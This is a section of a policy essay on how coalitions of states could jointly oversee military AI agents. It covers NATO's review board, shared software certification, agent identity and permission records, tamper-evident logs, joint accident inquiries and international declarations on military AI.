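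Mutual acceptance of test results would only save countries from repeating each other's tests. If country A accepted country B's tests of B's agent, somebody would still have to run the two countries' agents together under both countries' rules. B might also refuse to share its full results, because a list of the situations in which its agent fails would be valuable to an enemy. If B disclosed only that its agent had passed, A could not judge whether the tests resembled the operation. B could instead release the configuration it tested, the test conditions, and the date or event after which the results no longer apply. Whoever certified the network would then know when to ask for new evidence, and B could keep the list of failures secret.

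## Proposals for shared oversight

A test certificate is of little use to a coalition unless someone can withdraw it when the network changes. Each government can withdraw certificates for its own agents, but no public rule authorizes anyone to do so for a network of agents from several countries. Several proposals would use a shared body or shared records for part of this work.

| Proposal | What an overseer would see | Who could stop an agent | What states would disclose | Who would pay | Does it exist? |
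|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's review board | Self-assessments of NATO's own projects | The project's owner, not the board | Only what they volunteer | Probably NATO | Yes, as an adviser |
| Multinational certifier | Common source code and its test results | Each state, though the certifier could withdraw approval | Their changes to the common code | Undecided | No |
| Identity and authority records | Which agent acted, for whom and with what permission | The state that gave the permission | That the agent exists and may do this task | Each state, plus a share of common services | In civilian use |
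| Incident reports and protected logs | Failures, and whether anyone altered a record | Nobody directly | Some of their agents' failures | Probably each state | Not publicly for coalition agents |
| Joint investigation | The evidence behind one incident | Nobody directly | Records of that incident | Probably each state involved | Not as a standing system for AI agents |

### NATO's principles and its review board

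In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for using AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Under these principles, people must be clearly responsible for each AI application, and each application must have a well-defined use and be tested throughout its life. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

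These principles don't ensure that anyone checks the hand-offs between agents. NATO's text allows verification at "either a NATO and/or national level". In the hypothetical strike that killed twelve people, A could have checked its intelligence agent, B its planning agent and the headquarters its orchestrator. All three agents might have passed without anyone testing whether the date on A's report would reach C.

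The Data and AI Review Board helps put the principles into practice. Each member nominates one expert from government, a university, a company or civil society. According to NATO, the board produces toolkits, shares good practice and guides the alliance's own use of AI, while the people running NATO's projects periodically assess themselves against the principles. Members can apply the board's advice to their national agents if they wish. The board's listed functions don't include inspecting a member's agent or stopping any system, so it poses little threat to sovereignty but can't do much about a dangerous national agent.

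The board began work on a certification standard on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). NATO's revised AI strategy (2024) set broader goals, including assessment templates, review processes and parts of an alliance-wide testing system. NATO slides (2026) still list the board and a "Certification Standards Framework", but no finished standard appears to be public.

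NATO describes the standard as a process standard, so even when finished it would cover only how developers work. B could follow every step and still produce an agent that drops "probably" from A's reports. Once issued, the standard will bind NATO's own organisations but not its members.

The United States, the largest member, has also influenced the board's tools. According to Breaking Defense, a Pentagon official told a conference on responsible AI in defence that the United States and NATO had developed a toolkit together by adapting the American version to NATO's principles. The NATO version isn't public, so outsiders can't judge how much the other members changed.

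NATO could gain some control over states' agents without commanding them. In a NATO operation, it owns the coalition headquarters' network, so it could refuse to connect any agent that had not passed a joint assessment. B could still use its agent at home. The members would have to agree to this rule, and a commander who badly needed B's brigade might press for an exception. The board is already mandated to avoid "unnecessary barriers" to fast adoption, which could strengthen the commander's case.

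### One authority for common software

ECFR's July 2026 proposal would give more of the technical work to an independent multinational authority. The authority would certify, manage and distribute software whose source code every participating government could read. For example, it might test version 7 of the orchestrator and digitally sign the approved copy. Each country's computers would check the signature before running the software and reject any altered copy.

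The authority could withdraw its approval of version 7 after finding a fault, but a state could keep running it unless the members agreed to block unapproved versions. This would preserve each state's sovereignty at home. Partners on the coalition network would at least know that state B was using software the authority no longer approved.

ECFR's model is the Linux Foundation, which supports the open-source Linux operating system. Many companies adapt Linux, but none controls it. The comparison is useful but loose. A community of maintainers decides what goes into the core of Linux, and anyone can read the result. A military authority would have to keep some of its code from the public, and it might need 32 governments to agree on each repair. If each government independently had a 98 per cent chance of answering within a day, the chance of all 32 approving an urgent repair in that time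 would be at most 52 per cent. The members could instead let the authority issue emergency repairs at once and review them afterwards.

Open code reveals less about an AI agent than about ordinary software. Inspectors could see which tools the agent can call and which rules the code imposes on it, but they couldn't tell how its language model will interpret a sentence, because that depends on billions of numbers set during training. A commercial supplier may also keep those numbers secret.

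NATO already depends on such suppliers. OpenAI supplies models for NATO's cyber defence, and The News International's *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare* describes similar concern about restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite network. A certifier can test a supplier's model from outside, but can't make the company keep providing it. It would help if contracts gave NATO a tested copy of the model on its own computers and notice before any change. NATO's technology agency also plans to use data on how its staff use the models to assess competing products, according to UA.News' *OpenAI gives NATO AI models for cyber defense*. Having a realistic alternative supplier would probably give NATO more influence over a company than certifying its model would.

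The United States could decline to join. In that case, ECFR proposes that Europe and its partners build their own system, but an authority without the United States would not certify the software that the coalition's largest force uses. ECFR doesn't say how the members would divide the cost. If they paid in proportion to their military budgets, the member with the largest budget would pay the most and might expect the most influence.

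Agreements between two states are easier to reach than agreements among many. In September 2026, Britain and the United States planned a partnership to speed up "trusted, interoperable capabilities", according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. The partnership could produce working standards sooner than a negotiation among NATO's 32 members, but the other 30 might then have to accept standards they did not help write.

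### Three tiers of governance

The Australian framework by Reid and colleagues classifies networks of agents by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents, which helps explain why rules that work inside one army fail when several armies work together.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Why one agent's owner trusts another agent | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, for every agent | It knows where the agent came from | B's planning agent gives a task to B's logistics agent |
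| Federated governance | Several organisations, through an agreement | The agreement and shared systems vouch for it | B's planning agent asks C's for fuel through the coalition network |
| Open environment | Nobody has authority over the whole | It verifies the agent's claims, or doesn't trust it | B's agent exchanges messages with an unknown agent on the internet |

A coalition seems to belong in the federated tier. A NATO official called the alliance a "federated system of sovereign actors" in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Transformation Champions Align Efforts to Accelerate Digital Transformation and Improve Interoperability* (2026). But the framework is for organisations such as companies, which can usually turn to a court or a marketplace's owner when somebody breaks the agreement, and states seldom have an equivalent.

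| Control between companies | What happens between states |
|---|---|
| A contract requires each company to report incidents | A state can withhold a report on grounds of national security |
| A marketplace suspends an agent that breaks the rules | The headquarters can block the agent, but may lose that state's intelligence or forces |
| A deal takes effect only after a waiting period | This could work for a fuel order, but not for an incoming missile |
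| An automatic stop has a secret trigger, so that agents can't exploit it | Governments may refuse to let a rule they can't read halt their forces |
| Software rejects messages in the wrong format | This works, because each state can run the check itself |

Controls that each state can apply at its own gateway transfer well to multinational operations, unlike those that depend on a common enforcer. Joint testing is an intermediate case, because states can agree to it but the coalition may not be able to exclude a state that does not take part.

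Different pairs of coalition members may also fall into different tiers. Two close allies may share test results, incident reports and source code, while two other members share only a message format. A single label for the whole network would hide this difference. If one member tells another nothing about how it runs its agent, the second should treat that agent's messages almost as cautiously as a stranger's, even though the two are allies.

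### Records of who an agent is and what it may do

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* that most organisations can't tell what their AI systems can access or who is responsible when those systems cause harm. In companies, machine identities (those of programs, agents and devices) outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. At that ratio, a headquarters with 1,000 staff would have more than 80,000 machine identities to manage.

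A common record could work like this on the northern road:

1. B registers its planning agent, names the responsible officer and gives the agent a secret digital key for signing messages.
2. The officer gives it permission to request up to 60 tonnes of fuel for the brigade until six that evening.
3. The agent delegates part of the job to a second agent, with a limit of 30 tonnes. The record links this smaller permission to the original one.
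4. C's gateway checks the signatures, the limit and the time before it lets the request through.

This would stop an agent from passing on more authority than it has, provided software also adds up the delegated permissions. If B's agent gave three other agents permission for 30 tonnes each, every permission would be below the 60-tonne limit, but together they would allow 90. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that individually authorised steps can produce a result that nobody approved.

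B can stop its agent by cancelling the agent's permission, but the cancellation has to reach C's gateway. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who cuts an agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent agrees to a price above the new limit because it checked the limit only at the start. Permissions that expire quickly reduce this danger. An agent that sends a request every ten seconds could send 360 after a cancellation if its permission lasted an hour, but only 30 if it lasted five minutes. However, jamming could prevent renewal and stop an agent that is working properly. A coalition might therefore allow hour-long permissions for fuel requests but require a new permission for each strike.

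Secrecy also makes shared oversight difficult. Under Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents find one another, each agent publishes a card listing its abilities. This suits businesses, but an army may not want even its allies to know that it has an agent for tracking submarines. Each state could instead keep its own register and reveal only what a partner needs to check. The partner would learn that an agent is allowed to request 30 tonnes of fuel, but not what else it can do. States can also use cryptographic methods to prove that a request is within a limit without revealing the limit.

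If one state issued every agent's identity, it could cut any ally's agents off from the network. It would be safer for each state to issue identities to its own agents and for partners to agree to recognise them. The national registers would need a common format, and NATO has experience with standardisation. Military Times reports that the alliance already has hundreds of standardisation agreements on subjects such as air defence and data formats. A US government centre began a project on agent identity in 2026, so the first widely used standard may again be American.

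An identity record proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true. A's false report about the forestry crew would have carried a valid signature.

### Incident reports and protected logs

States must admit such errors before anyone can learn from them. Reid and colleagues note that public databases mostly record failures that have already caused visible harm. Companies find many subtler failures internally and have little reason to publish them. Armies have even less reason, because an enemy could exploit what they reveal.

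Pooling reports would still help states detect rare flaws. Suppose a flaw appears once in 1,000 tasks, and each of five states gives its agents 200 tasks a month. Each state would see the flaw about once every five months and might dismiss it as bad luck. Together they would see it about once a month and have a better chance of recognising the pattern.

A report could leave out the operation and the intelligence source, and describe only the kind of agent, the error, the conditions and the remedy. A trusted office could also remove the state's name. This won't always work, because naming a model identifies the state if only one of the five states uses it. Officers might also hide failures that could end their careers. A promise not to punish honest reports would help, as long as it didn't protect anyone who had deliberately ignored a danger.

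Logs address a different problem, which is that a state might change its records after something goes wrong. In the invented strike, A's original report noted that its picture was five weeks old. A protected log could preserve proof of that without showing the report to anyone:

1. A's software calculates a fingerprint of the report, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. It signs the fingerprint and sends it to a log, of which every state keeps a copy.
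3. After the strike, A shows the report to an investigator, who calculates the fingerprint again. If the two codes match, A has not changed the report.

A would have to add a random number to each report before calculating its fingerprint. Otherwise, a partner could guess the text of a short report and check whether the fingerprints matched. The log also shows when A's agent was busy, but A could hide most of that by submitting one combined fingerprint each hour.

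This method can't make A show the report, and it can't detect a report that A never logged. Reid and colleagues similarly note that a signature records that a participant vouched for an entry but doesn't prove that the action took place. Even so, a missing record would be harder to explain if every state held its fingerprint. In the Hawija case, a shared fingerprint would have established that the video existed, though not where the ministry had put it.

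### Investigating together

Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention sets out how several states can take part in investigating one civil aviation accident. The state where the accident happened leads the inquiry. The states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and manufactured may each send a representative, who can examine the evidence and question the findings. The inquiry's purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. These rules don't cover military aircraft, but a coalition could divide the work of an investigation among its members in a similar way.

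| Role in an air accident | Nearest equivalent in the invented strike |
|---|---|
| State where it happened | The country where the building stood |
| State of the operator | A, B and C for their own agents and aircraft, and the headquarters for the orchestrator |
| States of design and manufacture | The countries where the agents' suppliers are based |
| State whose citizens died | The families' country, which may send an expert |

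These states' right to take part is the most valuable feature. A similar right would have let a Dutch investigator join the American inquiry from the start after Hawija. Companies that supplied the models could attend as advisers, as aircraft manufacturers do, without controlling the conclusions.

The rule for choosing who leads an inquiry transfers less well. The state where the crash happened usually leads. In January 2020, Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. Iran therefore led the inquiry into its own forces' act, and Ukraine and Canada strongly criticised the result. In a war, the state where a strike happened may also be the enemy. A coalition could instead appoint a member whose agents and forces played no part, such as D in the invented case. D would still be an ally of the states under investigation, so the families might trust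 an outside body more.

Secrecy would limit any such inquiry. State A could let one cleared investigator from each state read its original report in A's building. It could allow them to publish the point at which the date disappeared, but not what the picture showed. States would have to agree to this before an operation, since a government that expects criticism is unlikely to agree afterwards.

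An inquiry also cannot stop an agent. In aviation, a state that receives a safety recommendation may reject it, but must answer within 90 days and give its reasons. This rule respects sovereignty but is far too slow for an agent in combat. Even a preliminary report, normally due within 30 days in aviation, would come too late, because a faulty agent that contributed to 50 strikes a day would have contributed to another 1,500 by then. Investigators would need to send urgent warnings within hours, and each state should decide in advance which warnings will lead it to suspend an agent.

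A safety inquiry would also not replace a legal one. Officers may speak more freely if investigators are not looking for someone to punish, but the families could learn what went wrong without anyone being held accountable.

### What international agreements ask of coalitions

The main international agreements and talks on military AI mostly concern what each state does with its own systems, and none sets out how states should oversee agents that work together.

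The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits come closest to the proposals above. The document from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, calls on states to keep audit trails, report incidents, test systems for defined uses and consider digital forensics (REAIM (2026)). It also says AI should support human judgement, not replace it, and calls on states to share information on their policies and oversight "where consistent with national security". A coalition whose members did all this would have better records for an inquiry, but the document doesn't oblige them to show those records to an ally.

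The A Coruña Declaration isn't binding, and support has fallen since 2024. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reports that 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day. By July, the list of signatories in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45, still below the more than 60 countries that endorsed the 2024 document. The list includes 24 of NATO's 32 members, but not the United States, nor Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, where NATO is building its eastern-flank data network. NATO therefore can't treat the declaration as a standard that all its members have accepted.

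The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear falling behind their adversaries. This dilemma is a better argument against limits on use than against audit trails, which slow an army down relatively little and help it find its own mistakes. According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), the summit's document left out proposals for a permanent dialogue and a network of experts, and the summit ended without naming a next host.

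The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states later endorsed it. The declaration, which is also voluntary, calls for well-defined uses, testing, trained operators and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each state makes these commitments about its own forces, so if state B's agent misbehaves on the coalition network, the declaration gives state C no right to have it switched off.

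The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 resolution called for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026. Neither resolution created an inspector or required coalition members to share records with each other.

Separate UN talks under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons concern lethal autonomous weapons. The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument, but left open whether it would be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026). A month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*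 (Khaama Press) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of a quick move to binding rules.

Most of the agents discussed here would probably fall outside such an instrument. The talks cover weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention in those functions, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). An agent that recommends a target to an officer is not such a weapon, even if the officer has only 36 seconds to respond. It is harder to classify a chain in which country A's agent identifies the target, B's assigns it and C's drone fires without anyone's approval, because only the combined system performs all of these functions. It would matter a great deal to coalitions whether the instrument applied to that combined system or only to C's drone.

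Britain's proposed Manchester Compact addresses AI developers more than armies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree on it at the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. The 10 Downing Street release *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: people keep control of AI and can step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI benefits the public. The release doesn't mention military coalitions.

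The compact could still help armed forces indirectly, because developers required to report flaws in their models would be warning military customers too. But governments might exempt military versions, and the United States, where many of NATO's suppliers are based, resists international regulation of AI. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, few people know what form the compact will take. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of the proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami later in December.
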